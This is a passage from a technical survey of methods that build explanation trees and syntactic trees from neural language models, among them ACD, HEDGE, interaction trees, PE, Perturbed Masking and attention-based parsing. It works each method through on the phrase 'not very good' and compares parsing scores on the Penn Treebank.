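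Splitting has the same problem. Applied to groups instead of words, the difference d from the last section is −0.2 − (−0.2) − 0.9 + 0 = −0.9 for a cut after *not* and −0.2 − (−0.2) − 0.6 + 0 = −0.6 for a cut after *very*. A rule that uses the lowest signed score cuts after *not*, but one that uses the smallest absolute score cuts after *very*.

The signed rules also depend on which class the scores describe. In a two-class model the probabilities add up to 1, so switching the explained class changes the sign of every interaction. The hypothetical model scores the phrase at −0.2, so its prediction is negative, and several published methods explain the output for the predicted class.

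| Rule | Scores for the positive class | Scores for the negative class |
|---|---|---|
| Merge neighbours, highest signed score | [not [very good]] | [[not very] good] |
| Merge neighbours, largest size | [[not very] good] | [[not very] good] |
| Split at the lowest signed score | [not [very good]] | [[not very] good] |
| Split at the smallest size | [[not very] good] | [[not very] good] |
| Merge any two words, highest signed score | [not [very good]] | *not* with *good*, then *very* |
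| Merge any two words, largest size | *not* with *good*, then *very* | *not* with *good*, then *very* |

These scores produce the grammatical tree only if the rule counts signs and the scores describe the class the model did not predict.

### Growing phrases word by word

Singh and colleagues' agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD) builds its tree from the bottom up. It takes a sentence, a trained model and a function that scores any group of words. Singh and colleagues use contextual decomposition as the scoring function, but the procedure works with any other.

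1. Score each word and put the words in a queue, highest score first.
2. Take the top-scoring group from the queue, along with any others within a set percentage of its score, and add them to the tree. The setting for text is 90.
3. Extend each group just taken by one neighbouring word, on the left or the right. The priority of the new group is its score minus the score of the group it grew from.
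4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the tree includes every word. The output is the tree with a score at each node.

We can run this on *not very good* by scoring each group with the model's output for that group alone. The procedure starts with *good*, which scores 0.6. Adding *very* raises the score by 0.3 to 0.9, so *very good* comes next. Adding *not* then lowers the score by 1.1, so the whole phrase comes last. The result is [not [very good]], the same tree that Singh and colleagues give. With scores for the negative class, the procedure starts with *not* (0.2) and produces [[not very] good].

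The priority in step 3 includes what the added word contributes by itself, so it is not strictly an interaction score. For example, words don't interact in a model that only adds up their ratings. Yet given three words rated 1, 3 and 2, ACD starts from the middle word, gains 2 by adding the third and 1 by adding the first, and returns [first [middle third]]. An ACD tree therefore reflects both how strongly words act together and how strongly each one favours the class.

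If groups grew only by single words, two longer phrases could never join directly. One of the paper's examples shows such a join, so the software evidently merges groups when they meet. In that example, an LSTM correctly treats *a great ensemble cast* as positive and *n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary* as negative, but rates the two together as positive. Unlike a list of word scores, the tree shows which join the model gets wrong.

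A tree's stability depends on the scores used to build it. Singh and colleagues tested this only on images. They altered pictures of handwritten digits with five standard attacks, which make small changes designed to fool a network, and compared the order in which pixels joined the tree before and after. The correlations were between 0.59 and 0.76. When they kept the clustering but replaced contextual decomposition with occlusion, which blanks out a group of pixels and records the change in the network's output, the correlations fell to between 0.13 and 0.26.

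### Scoring a phrase apart from its context

Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) kept the clustering but changed the scores in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*. They argue that the extra effect of joining two phrases is well defined only if each phrase's score does not depend on the words around it. Contextual decomposition does not meet this requirement because it uses the surrounding words when it splits a nonlinear function's output into shares.

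Their simpler algorithm, Sampling and Occlusion, replaces the words around a phrase with samples from a language model and averages the effect of removing the phrase:

score(p) = average over sampled contexts of [ output with p − output with p padded out ]

In the running example, removing *very good* from *not very good* leaves the rating at −0.2, so plain occlusion gives *very good* a score of 0. If the sampler fills the first position with *not* in one draw out of ten and with a word that has no effect in the other nine, the score becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.81, which is much closer to the effect *very good* has on its own in this model.

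A second algorithm, Sampling and Contextual Decomposition, applies the same averaging inside the network. Wherever a nonlinear function σ is applied to a value h, the phrase's share of σ(h) is the average of σ(h) − σ(h − β) over sampled contexts, where β is the part of h that comes from the phrase. In the experiments, both algorithms used 20 samples of the 10 words adjacent to the phrase.

Jin and colleagues used the clustering method of Singh and colleagues on TACRED, a dataset about relations between people and organisations, and added no tree-building rule of their own. With a threshold on the scores, the method isolated *a sister* followed by a person's name as a pattern the model used to predict that two people are siblings.

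For film reviews, they used the parse trees that come with the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of review sentences in which people rated every phrase. The groups in those pictures come from the treebank and only the scores come from the model, so the pictures don't show that a model's interactions produce grammatical trees. The published code, INK Lab @ USC's *hierarchical explanation neural sequence models* (2020), has an option that builds the tree by clustering instead.

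### Splitting at the weakest interaction

HEDGE, the method of Chen and colleagues, takes a text and the label the model predicted for it, then splits the text into smaller and smaller spans.

1. Treat the whole text as one span.
2. For every current span and every place to cut it, compute the interaction between the two halves.
3. Make the cut with the lowest interaction, and record the new set of spans.
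4. Repeat until every word stands alone, which takes n − 1 cuts for n words.

As an objective, steps 2 and 3 are

min over spans, min over cuts, of φ(left half, right half | current spans)

where φ is the Shapley interaction index for spans, with two neighbouring spans as context. Each value therefore needs at most 16 outputs of the model. The method computes n(n − 1)/2 of these values, which for 20 words makes 190 values and at most 3,040 model runs.

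Chen and colleagues describe the chosen cut as the weakest interaction, but the formula takes the lowest signed value, so a strongly negative interaction counts as weaker than one of zero. They use the model's probability for the predicted label, so for *not very good* the cut after *not* has a value of +0.9 and the cut after *very* has a value of +0.6. HEDGE therefore cuts after *very* and returns [[not very] good].

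A separate function gives each span its importance score:

ψ(span) = f(predicted label | span) − highest f(any other label | span)

Here f is the model's output for the span by itself. This score sets how strong each span's colour is in a picture of the tree, but does not affect where the cuts fall.

Running a model on a fragment is risky, as Jin and colleagues showed. They trained an LSTM on reviews and also on single words with the wrong labels. It classified reviews as accurately as before, but its scores for isolated phrases now had a correlation of −0.38 with the word weights of a linear model. The correlation for their own two algorithms stayed above 0.60.

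The interaction φ can be used to merge the strongest pair as easily as to cut at the weakest, but Chen and colleagues found that merging did worse. In the LSTM's tree for *a waste of good performance*, merging did not bring *waste* and *good* together until the last step, whereas splitting produced *waste of good* as an intermediate group. Their explanation is that the lower levels contain more spans, so the approximate scores have larger errors there, and merging carries those errors upwards.

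This is plausible, but the only evidence is one sentence, and the grouping counted as a success there is grammatically wrong. English groups the phrase as [a [waste [of [good performance]]]], so *waste of good* is not a constituent.

### Interaction trees and the sign problem

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Building Interpretable Interaction Trees for Deep NLP Models*, merge neighbours and count only size. Their interaction score treats a group S as a single player in the Shapley game and compares its value with the values of its words:

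B(S) = φ(S as one player) − Σ φ(each word of S, with the rest of S absent)

For two words, this is equal to the Shapley interaction index. For two groups, the interaction between them is whatever remains after subtracting the interactions inside each group:

B(a, b) = B(a and b together) − B(a) − B(b)

At each step the method merges the neighbours a and b with the highest density:

r(a, b) = |B(a, b)| / ( |B(a, b)| + |B(a′, a)| + |B(b, b′)| + |φ(a)| + |φ(b)| )

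Here a′ is the group to the left of a, and b′ is the group to the right of b. A pair has a high density if its interaction is large compared with its members' other interactions and their own contributions. In the example, r(not, very) = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.05 + 0.57 + 0.02) = 0.28 and r(very, good) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.25 + 0.02 + 0.38) = 0.07, so the tree is [[not very] good].

The interactions at the nodes of every possible interaction tree add up to B for the whole sentence, so a correct total is not evidence for one tree over another. For *not very good*, the total is −0.6. The tree [[not very] good] divides it into −0.25 and −0.35, and [not [very good]] divides it into 0.05 and −0.65.

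Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows what signed rules miss. They built 2,048 small models with known structure, each a logical formula over 11 inputs, each 0 or 1. Half of the models combine groups of inputs with AND and join the results with OR, and the other half do the reverse. The interaction between two inputs is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 if they are joined by AND and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 if they are joined by OR. The table shows the share of the true groups that each method recovered.

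| Method | Models with AND groups | Models with OR groups |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction trees | 96.6% | 98.9% |
| Merging neighbours by signed Shapley interaction | 99.8% | 0% |
| Merging neighbours by size of Shapley interaction | 61.3% | 61.2% |
| HEDGE | 99.8% | 0% |
| Random trees (both kinds of model) | 27.8% | 27.8% |

The F1 scores were much lower, at most 46%, because every method joins two groups at a time and so adds groups that the true structure lacks.

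The signed methods found none of the OR groups. This matters for text because redundant evidence, such as *bad* and *awful* in the same review, behaves like an OR. The interaction between the two words is negative for the predicted label, so a signed rule keeps them apart. But formulas over 11 inputs are far simpler than a language model, so the result doesn't show that interaction trees recover the groups a language model uses.

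### Letting distant words join

ACD, HEDGE and interaction trees produce only contiguous spans. Most English constituents are also contiguous, so this restriction makes the trees partly match English grammar regardless of the model. For a ten-word sentence, it leaves about one in 7,000 of the possible binary trees.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether merging only neighbouring groups loses much. They checked how often, in the first five merges on SST-2, a version of SST with positive and negative labels, some pair of distant groups had a higher density than the neighbours the method merged. This happened in at most 3% of cases for BERT, at most 7% for a convolutional network, and up to 16% and 19% for two LSTM-based models.

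These rates are probably too low. The density formula has four neighbouring interactions in its denominator for distant pairs and two for neighbours, so a distant pair needs a larger interaction to reach the same density. In *not very good*, the distant pair *not* and *good* still has the higher density, at 0.65 / (0.65 + 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.57 + 0.38) = 0.34, compared with 0.28 for *not* and *very*.

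Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Hierarchical Explanation Generation Method Based on Feature Interaction Detection*, drop the restriction to neighbouring words. They argue that a method for transformers has no reason to keep it, because self-attention relates all words to one another in parallel. Some tasks also depend on distant words. In one of their examples, a model has to combine *has a* in one place with *available* in another to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

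Their method starts from any existing attribution method, which they call Algo, and measures how much the score of one group changes when another group is missing:

φ(i, j) = | Algo(i) − Algo without j (i) | + | Algo(j) − Algo without i (j) |

It then merges the two groups with the highest φ, wherever they are in the sentence, and repeats.

The simplest choice of Algo is leave-one-out, which scores a group by how much the output changes when the group is removed. Both halves of the formula are then the same when written in terms of the model's outputs, so φ(i, j) is twice the size of the joint effect of i and j with all the other words present. In the running example, φ is 0.4 for *very*–*good*, 1.0 for *not*–*very* and 1.8 for *not*–*good*, so the method joins *not* with *good* and adds *very* last. If it could merge only neighbours, it would return [[not very] good].

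A 20-word sentence needs 361 interaction scores at about three model runs each, and storing earlier outputs saves about half of the runs.

The other scoring method Ju and colleagues tested is LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs for random masked copies of the input and uses its weights as word scores. To score the remaining words when a group is removed, they reused only the copies in which that group was already masked. This roughly halves the data but keeps the scores stable. To save computation, they stopped this version after ten merges, so it builds only a partial tree for longer texts.

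Different choices of Algo can produce different trees for the same sentence and model. Ju and colleagues consider this reasonable, since the scores of different methods mean different things. But it makes the tree harder to treat as a stand-in for syntax, because a sentence's grammar does not depend on the scoring method.

Letting distant words merge makes the tree harder to read. Its branches may cross when it is drawn above the sentence, so Ju and colleagues show one row per merge, containing only the new group. In their deletion tests, letting any two groups merge did better than letting only neighbours merge.

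### PE and hyperbolic distances

PE (Chen, Li and colleagues, *PE*, 2024) also lets distant words join, and is designed for speed. In three steps, it combines the model's output with distances between the word vectors inside the model.

PE first projects each word vector into hyperbolic space, represented as a ball of radius 1. A point at Euclidean distance r from the centre has a hyperbolic distance of 2 tanh⁻¹(r) from it, which is 1.1 at r = 0.5 and 2.9 at r = 0.9. The space therefore has more room towards the edge, much as a tree has more branches further from its root. PE trains one projection that places texts near a point representing their label, and another that reproduces distances and depths in dependency trees.

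Second, PE measures contributions by group ablation instead of averaging over many subsets as the Shapley value does. The argument for this shortcut is that a language model can fill gaps from context, so the smaller subsets add little. The pair *very*–*good* is a reason to doubt this, because its interaction changes sign once *not* is present.

Third, it gives each pair of words a cost, merges the cheapest pair, adds the new group to the queue and repeats:

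cost(i, j) = −contribution(i, j) + α₁ × distance(i, j) + ½ α₂ × [ depth(i) + depth(j) ]

Here distance(i, j) comes from the label projection, depth is a word's distance from the centre in the syntax projection, and α₁ and α₂ are weights between 0 and 1. Without the last two terms, the pair with the lowest value in the running example is *not*–*very*, which has the largest group ablation score for the predicted class, 0.8. Because group ablation is an attribution score, not an interaction score, PE can merge two words that do not interact.

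The syntax term adds up the depths of two words in the dependency tree and ignores whether a grammatical link connects them. In *I prefer a morning flight*, *prefer* has depth 0, *I* and *flight* have depth 1, and *a* and *morning* have depth 2. PE trains the squared distance from the centre to match the depth, so before weighting the term is 0.5 for *prefer*–*flight*, 1.21 for *morning*–*flight* and 1.41 for *a*–*morning*. The term favours words near the top of the tree, so it works against small constituents such as *morning flight*.

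An example in the paper fits this pattern. For *What is the temperature at the center of the earth?*, a group of four words contains *center* when the syntax term is on, but a second *the* instead when it is off.

Chen, Li and colleagues present the merging as a form of minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total value that connects all points. They also offer a proof that it minimises a known clustering objective, which multiplies each pair's value by the size of the smallest group that contains both words, then sums the results. The proof does not work as printed, because the objective is meant for similarities, where a high value means that two words belong together, and PE uses it with values where low means they belong together. For example, if the pairs among three words have values of 1, 2 and 3, merging the lowest pair first gives 2 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 3 × 3 = 17, but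 merging the highest first gives 2 × 3 + 3 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 15. Merging the lowest pair first remains a sensible rule of thumb, but the proof does not guarantee that the tree is optimal.

PE is fast, taking 2.2 seconds per text on Yelp reviews, compared with 16.2 and 20.4 seconds for the two versions of Ju and colleagues' method and 70.3 seconds for HEDGE. But PE learns its syntax projection from the Penn Treebank, so its trees are parser-free only when α₂ is 0.

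### What the algorithms cannot return

The table shows each published rule applied to the running example, using scores for the class the model predicted. For ACD, the scores are the model's outputs for each group alone. PE is used without its distance terms.

| Method | Search | Does the sign count? | Distant words? | Tree for *not very good* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACD | grows groups by one word | yes | no | [[not very] good] |
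| HEDGE | splits spans | yes | no | [[not very] good] |
| Interaction trees | merges groups | no | no | [[not very] good] |
| Ju and colleagues (leave-one-out) | merges groups | no | yes | *not* with *good*, then *very* |
| PE | merges groups | yes | yes | [[not very] good] |

None of them groups *very* with *good*, although the model rates *very good* higher than any other combination of words. Another model could give different results.

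Some structures cannot be built, whatever the scores. A tree cannot contain overlapping groups such as *not very* and *very good*, even if the model relies on both. HEDGE, interaction trees and the method of Ju and colleagues join two groups or split one in two at each step, so they cannot put three words in one flat group, as the Penn Treebank does with many noun phrases. Methods that only group neighbouring words also cannot produce crossing links, such as those in the JetBlue sentence from the first section.

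Dropping that limit allows groups such as *not* … *good*, which have no single start and end, so the usual F1 score for constituents does not apply to them. The methods also do not mark one member of a group as its head, so turning their output into a dependency tree requires a further rule.

The most serious limitation is that the merging and splitting procedures produce a tree even when there are no interactions to find. If a model only adds up word scores, every interaction is zero and every pair ties. Software that takes the first of several equal values would merge the first two words, then add the third, and so on, giving a tree that branches to the left. HEDGE, breaking ties the same way, would cut off one word at a time from the start. That rule matched the reference tree for *I prefer a morning flight* in the first section, so a model with no interactions could appear to have learned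 English syntax.

Most methods estimate scores from samples, so scores are rarely exactly zero, but noise then determines which pair is joined when scores are nearly equal. Zhang and colleagues found that Shapley values became stable with 1,000 or more samples per word, and that BERT needed more than the other models. The density r can also flag weak joins, because it is close to zero when a join has almost no interaction behind it. A threshold like the one Jin and colleagues used for TACRED would remove such joins, leaving a partial tree.

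## Building trees from the model's internal signals

Each explanation tree in the last section explains a single prediction, so explaining a different class can reorder its groups even though the sentence's grammar stays the same. Other researchers therefore measure how a pretrained language model relates the words of a sentence, with no label to explain. They use neither a parser nor a trained probe, but several of their methods still rely on a treebank for smaller things, such as identifying the root word or choosing a layer.

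### Scores for trees built without a model

English verbs usually come before their objects and prepositions before their noun phrases, so English trees mostly branch to the right. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2020) measured how well this pattern alone predicts the trees in the Penn Treebank in *Are Pre-trained Language Models Aware of Phrases?* Splitting off one word at a time from the start of the sentence gives an F1 of 39.4%, compared with 18.1% for random trees and 8.7% for trees that branch to the left.

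The right-branching tree does less well in other languages. *Holographic Neural PCFG for Unsupervised Parsing* (Yamaki, Mochihashi and colleagues, 2026) reports its scores in ten of them, ranging from 34.2% in Polish to 9.8% in Japanese, where the left-branching tree gets 29.4%. A method with a built-in bias toward right-branching trees therefore looks better in English than it would elsewhere. The paper also reports that trees that always join two groups at a time can score at most 84.3% in English and 56.7% in German, because treebanks contain flat groups that such trees cannot reproduce.

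The simplest comparison tree for dependencies links every word to the next one. *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence* (Hoover, Sordoni and colleagues, 2021) reports that 49% of the links in 1,700 newspaper sentences join neighbouring words, so this tree has a UUAS of 49%, compared with 22% for random trees.

Even the shape of a dependency tree is partly predictable. Moscoso del Prado Martín (2026), in *A Data-free Universal Prior over Syntactic Structures*, describes a process that grows a tree one word at a time without looking at any language data. A new word attaches to word i with a probability proportional to

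(kᵢ + 1)^α, with α between 0 and 1

where kᵢ is the number of dependents that word i already has. If α is 0.5, a word with three dependents is twice as likely to get the next one as a word with none. The probability of a finished tree is a sum over all the orders in which the process could have built it, averaged over the values of α.

In all 138 languages that Moscoso del Prado Martín examined, this process gave real dependency trees a higher probability than they would have if all trees were equally likely. In 33 of 34 languages, its probabilities also correlated moderately with those of a grammar estimated from a treebank. The process ignores the words themselves and cannot parse a sentence, but the results show that real trees, unlike uniformly random ones, tend to have a few words with many dependents. Scoring above random trees is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned which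 words belong together.

### How hiding one word affects another

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, built dependency trees from BERT by hiding words in pairs. To measure how much *morning* affects *flight* in *I prefer a morning flight*, their method takes three steps:

1. Replace *flight* with a mask token, run BERT, and keep the vector it computes at that position.
2. Replace *morning* with a mask token as well, run BERT again, and keep the new vector at the position of *flight*.
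3. Take the distance between the two vectors.

For any two words i and j, this is

impact of j on i = ‖ hᵢ(i hidden) − hᵢ(i and j hidden) ‖

where hᵢ is the vector at the position of word i. The impact is an attribution score, with the mask token as the replacement input and the vector for a hidden word as the output. If a word consists of several subword tokens, the method hides all of them and averages the impact over the tokens of the affected word.

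Repeating the steps for every pair fills the impact matrix, a table with a row for each affected word and a column for each word that affects it. A 20-word sentence needs 210 model runs, 20 with one word hidden and 190 with two.

Wu and colleagues then treat each entry as the score of a possible link and look for the dependency tree with the highest total score. Unlike the merging and splitting rules in the last section, the algorithms for this step find the best of all possible trees. The Eisner algorithm finds the best structure for each short span and combines these into longer spans, which produces a projective tree, meaning one without crossing links. The Chu-Liu/Edmonds algorithm picks the highest-scoring head for each word. If these links form a loop, it treats the loop as one unit and chooses again. Its trees may contain crossing links.

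The impact matrix does not show which word is the root, so Wu and colleagues took the root from the treebank. They did the same for the comparison trees and acknowledge that using the treebank's root may raise the scores slightly. The table gives UAS in per cent.

| Tree | Newspaper sentences of up to 10 words | 1,000 English sentences of any length |
|---|---|---|
| Next word as head | 49.5 | 35.0 |
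| Previous word as head | 20.6 | 10.7 |
| BERT with random weights | 16.9 | 10.2 |
| BERT, Eisner, vector distance | 58.6 | 41.7 |
| BERT, Eisner, change in probability | 52.7 | 34.1 |
| BERT, Chu-Liu/Edmonds, vector distance | 51.5 | 33.2 |

The row labelled "change in probability" uses a different impact score, the drop in the probability that BERT gives the hidden word.

BERT's training clearly matters, since the best trees score more than 30 points above those from a BERT with random weights. Their lead over the next-word rule is much smaller, and when sentences of any length are included, only one of the three versions beats the rule. The ban on crossing links, a fact about English supplied from outside the model, adds 8.5 points to that version's score.

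Some of the errors concern only the direction of a link. In *on Sunday*, for example, the method makes *on* the head and the treebank makes *Sunday* the head, and linguists have defended both choices. When direction is ignored, the best version has a UUAS of 52.1% on sentences of any length, compared with 39.9% for the next-word rule, and its lead grows from 6.7 to 12.2 points.

Wu and colleagues also split sentences into constituents from the top down. At each step they choose the cut that keeps the average impact high within the parts and low between them. Their trees have an F1 of 42.1% on the Penn Treebank's test sentences, compared with 39.8% for the right-branching tree. The gain comes from short phrases. The method finds 44.6% of noun phrases, while the right-branching tree finds 25.0%. It does worse on verb phrases, finding 47.0% compared with 71.8%.

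As a practical test, they gave the trees to a classifier that judges the sentiment towards one aspect of a product or restaurant. The classifier uses a tree to decide which words are close to that aspect. Here they took the root from the impact matrix instead of the treebank. On laptop reviews, accuracy was 76.0% with BERT's trees, 76.1% with trees from a parser, and 74.4% with chains of neighbouring words. On restaurant reviews, the three figures were 81.2%, 81.0% and 80.8%. BERT's trees can replace the parser's in this classifier, but its accuracy depends so little on the tree that the test is weak evidence of the trees' quality.

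Hoover and colleagues used almost the same procedure to test a specific hypothesis, that words which predict each other well tend to have a grammatical link. Their score is the mutual information between two words, given the rest of the sentence:

score(i, j) = log [ p(word i | i hidden) / p(word i | i and j hidden) ]

If BERT gives *flight* a probability of 0.20 when it can use *morning* and 0.05 when it can't, the score is log 4, or about 1.4. A score of zero means *morning* doesn't change the probability of *flight*. Hoover and colleagues add the scores for the two directions of each word pair and use the Eisner algorithm to find the projective tree with the highest total.

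On the 1,700 newspaper sentences, the trees from BERT's base version had a UUAS of 46%. DistilBERT did best of the seven transformers tested, at 48%, just below the 49% from simply linking each word to the next. Trees built from the scores of Word2Vec, an older model that gives each word the same vector in every sentence, reached 39%.

This is because BERT's trees also mostly link neighbouring words, with 72% of their links between neighbours, compared with 49% in the treebank. BERT's trees contain 21% of the treebank's links between words that are not neighbours, and random trees contain 10%. So the scores contain some information about longer links, but not enough to make up for the neighbour links that BERT's trees miss.

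Hoover and colleagues tested several other ways to find support for the hypothesis. Scoring parts of speech instead of words did not help, and neither did using a model trained to reconstruct treebank trees, which scored 45%, compared with 44% for an ordinary model of the same type. Trees were no better for sentences that the models predicted more confidently. Across ten languages, trees from a multilingual BERT were more accurate than linking neighbouring words in English, French, German and Spanish, equally accurate in Czech and Russian, and less accurate in Chinese, Korean, Polish and Turkish.

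They conclude that statistical dependence between words is a poor guide to grammatical dependence. The better scores of Perturbed Masking are consistent with this, because it uses vectors, which hold more information than the probability of one word. When Wu and colleagues used probabilities instead, their trees also scored below the next-word rule on sentences of any length.

### Attention between words

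Kim and colleagues build trees from attention weights, without hiding any words. For each word, an attention head in a transformer computes weights that add up to 1 and show how much the head draws on every word in the sentence. They assume that two neighbouring words belong to the same constituent if their attention weights are similar. The method computes the distance between the weights of each pair of neighbours, cuts the sentence where the distance is largest, and repeats this on both parts. It can also use distances between the words' hidden vectors.

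They then add a preference for right-branching trees, which raises the distances near the start of the sentence:

new dᵢ = dᵢ + λ × (average distance) × (1 − (i − 1) / (m − 1))

Here m is the number of gaps, and λ is 1.5 in the experiments. The distances in this example are hypothetical.

| Gap | I / prefer | prefer / a | a / morning | morning / flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the model | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
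| Added preference | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Total | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

The model's own distances put the first cut after *prefer* and give ((I prefer) (a (morning flight))), the tree with an F1 of 0.75 in the first section. The added preference is a rule about English, and it alone moves the first cut to after *I*, which makes the tree match the reference exactly.

Without the added preference, Kim and colleagues' eight pretrained models scored between 32.4% and 40.1% on the Penn Treebank. Only the base version of XLNet, which learns to predict words in many different orders, beat the right-branching tree's 39.4%. The same network with random weights scored about 20%. With the preference, all eight scored between 41.3% and 48.3%.

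These figures also depend on annotated trees because Kim and colleagues used a validation set with reference trees to pick each model's best combination of layer, attention head and distance measure. A base-sized model has 348 such combinations. They also tested the method on shorter sentences without punctuation, using a parser's output as the reference. On this test, right-branching trees scored over 50%, while the base version of XLNet scored 39.3% at best.

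Like Wu and colleagues, Kim and colleagues found that the model's internal signals mostly carry information about short phrases. XLNet's trees contained 56% of the noun phrases and 68% of the adverb phrases, but only 26% of the verb phrases. Right-branching trees contained 24%, 38% and 71%, respectively.

Attention can also reflect relations other than grammar, such as two words that refer to the same person or have similar meanings. Jian and Reddy (2023), in *Syntactic Substitutability as Unsupervised Dependency Syntax*, filter these out with a version of Harris's substitution test. If *kids* is the subject of *run* in *the kids run in a park*, then *girls* could take its place without changing the structure. Their method has four steps:

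1. For each word, let BERT propose replacements with the same part of speech.
2. Run BERT on each of the resulting sentences and collect the attention weights of the replaced position.
3. Average these weights over the replacements.
4. Find the tree with the highest total weight, ignoring direction and allowing crossing links.

Averaging over word replacements should weaken relations that depend on one particular word and preserve grammatical ones. With ten replacements per word, UUAS rose from 44.3% to 46.4% on the 1,000 English sentences and from 55.7% to 57.6% on newspaper sentences of up to ten words. The gains are small but grew steadily with the number of replacements. The method uses some annotation, since a part-of-speech tagger restricts the replacements and the layer was chosen using a validation set with reference trees.

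Changing the reference annotation had a much larger effect. When Jian and Reddy scored the same trees against a version that makes function words such as *to* and *on* the heads of their phrases, UUAS rose from 46.4% to 59.0%.

Jian and Reddy's strongest result comes from sentences in which a clause separates the subject from its verb, such as *The pilot that the minister likes cooks*. Linking neighbouring words never works here, because the word before *cooks* is *likes*. Their trees linked the subject, or its article, to the verb in 79.5% of cases, compared with 8.9% for a mutual-information method by Zhang and Hashimoto. Most of this difference comes from using attention, which reached 71.1% even without replacements. The sentences all follow fixed templates, so the result may not carry over to ordinary text.

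The next table compares UUAS on the same 1,000 English sentences. The last two rows use an algorithm by Limisiewicz and colleagues, which selects the attention heads that best match each grammatical relation.

| Method | UUAS (%) | Information from annotated data |
|---|---|---|
| Linking neighbours | 40–42 | none |
| Mutual information, multilingual BERT | 43 | none |
| Attention, one layer | 44.3 | choice of layer |
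| Attention with replacements | 46.4 | choice of layer, part-of-speech tagger |
| Perturbed Masking | 52.1 | root word |
| Selected attention heads | 59.9 | trees for 1,000 other sentences |
| Selected heads with replacements | 62.0 | trees for 1,000 other sentences |

The scores rise with the amount of annotation, though Perturbed Masking scores well given only the root word. The methods use different versions of BERT, so small differences between rows mean little.

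*Surrogate Fidelity* found that attention patterns did not correlate with causal effects, so trees built from attention show which words the heads attend to but may not show which words affect the model's predictions.

### Trees that approximate the model's computation

Another approach looks for the tree-shaped computation closest to what the model does. In *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022) compare a transformer with a network that builds a sentence's meaning from the bottom up. The bottom-up network computes a vector for *very good* from *very* and *good* alone, so the vector is the same in every sentence. A transformer can use the whole sentence at every step, but if its vector for *very good* hardly changes when it can't use the rest of the sentence, it processes the phrase much as the bottom-up network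 would.

To test this, the method computes two vectors for every span. One comes from an ordinary run. For the other, it blocks attention to all words outside the span, usually from some middle layer onwards. The distance between the two vectors measures how much the span depends on its context, and the best tree is the one whose spans have the lowest total distance:

tree(S) = the tree T that minimises Σ d( vector of p in S, vector of p alone ), summed over all spans p in T

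Suppose the distance is 0.1 for *very good* and 0.4 for *not very*. The two possible trees for *not very good* differ only in which of these pairs they group together, so the method picks the pair with the smaller distance and returns [not [very good]].

Murty and colleagues prove that this total is an upper bound on the error of the best bottom-up network. A large enough bottom-up network can produce exactly the vector that each span has on its own. That network's error is the total distance, and the best network can't do worse. The bound is exact if a span's vector on its own is also the single vector closest to all of the span's vectors in context. In their experiments, though, they build the tree by splitting greedily from the top down, which may miss the tree with the lowest total.

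They also measure how tree-like a model is by subtracting the best tree's total distance from the average for random trees, which gives 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.15 in the example. The subtraction is needed because a model that ignores context would have low distances for every tree.

Murty and colleagues trained eight small transformers on tasks such as turning sentences into logical formulas and carrying out nested operations on lists. Seven of the eight became more tree-like during training. On two of the three tasks, the trees also came to match the known grammar more closely.

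One test of whether the trees reflect the model's behaviour was to add noise to one word and measure how much the vector of another word changed. In six of the eight models, noise from a word in the same constituent had a larger effect than noise from an equally distant word outside it. With random trees, the two effects were about the same. Because this test intervenes on the model, it provides stronger evidence than a match with a treebank.

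However, the models learned these trees from tasks whose answers depend on sentence structure. When Murty and colleagues trained the same kind of network to fill in hidden words, as BERT does, none of the models developed trees that matched the grammar. They used little training data, so the result doesn't rule out such trees in a large pretrained model. To choose the layer where the blocking starts, they also compared the trees with reference trees.

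In *StructLens*, Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues (2026) study autoregressive models without applying a linguistic standard, arguing that a model's own structure need not follow a linguist's. At each layer, they define the similarity between two tokens' hidden vectors as 1 / (1 + distance) and compute the tree with the highest total similarity. They show that, because links may only run from an earlier token to a later one, the best tree attaches each token to the most similar token before it.

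The rule excludes many grammatical trees. In *I prefer a morning flight*, *a* and *morning* both depend on *flight*, which comes later. The rule makes each attach to an earlier word, but neither has a grammatical link to one. The tree can therefore contain at most two of the four reference links, whatever the model computes, and linking each word to its neighbour also finds two.

Sakajo and colleagues measure how local the trees are by calculating the share of connected four-token groups in a tree that form an unbroken run of text. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, this share rises towards the middle layers and then falls. It drops when they shuffle the input, so it depends on natural word order. In OLMo 2, whose training checkpoints are public, short runs appear early in training and longer ones later.

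These patterns show how the models group neighbouring tokens, but not that the groups are constituents. A plain chain of neighbours has a share of 100%, so a higher share can just mean that the tree looks more like that chain.

### Systems trained to find trees

The methods so far read trees from models built for another purpose. Unsupervised parsers learn from unannotated text to produce trees. Many use a probabilistic grammar, a list of rules such as A → B C, each with a probability. Training adjusts these probabilities to make the sentences in the text as likely as possible, where a sentence's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all its possible trees. The parser then returns the most probable tree for a new sentence.

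Yamaki and colleagues' parser, Hol-PCFG, belongs to this family. It computes each rule's probability from vectors for the symbols instead of with a large neural network, which cuts the number of parameters for scoring rules by 99.94% compared with an earlier parser. Trained only to give sentences high probability, it has an F1 of 64.6% on the Penn Treebank. A version that also uses paraphrases written by a large language model reaches 68.1%. Its training rewards trees whose word groups recur across the paraphrases, on the assumption that people and models tend to keep constituents together when they rephrase a sentence.

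| Tree | F1 on the Penn Treebank (%) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Left-branching | 8.7 | Kim and colleagues |
| Random | 18.1 | Kim and colleagues |
| BERT (base), attention distances | 32.4 | Kim and colleagues |
| Right-branching | 39.4–39.8 | Kim and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, Yamaki and colleagues |
| XLNet (base), attention distances | 40.1 | Kim and colleagues |
| BERT, Perturbed Masking | 42.1 | Wu and colleagues |
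| XLNet (base), attention distances with added preference | 48.3 | Kim and colleagues |
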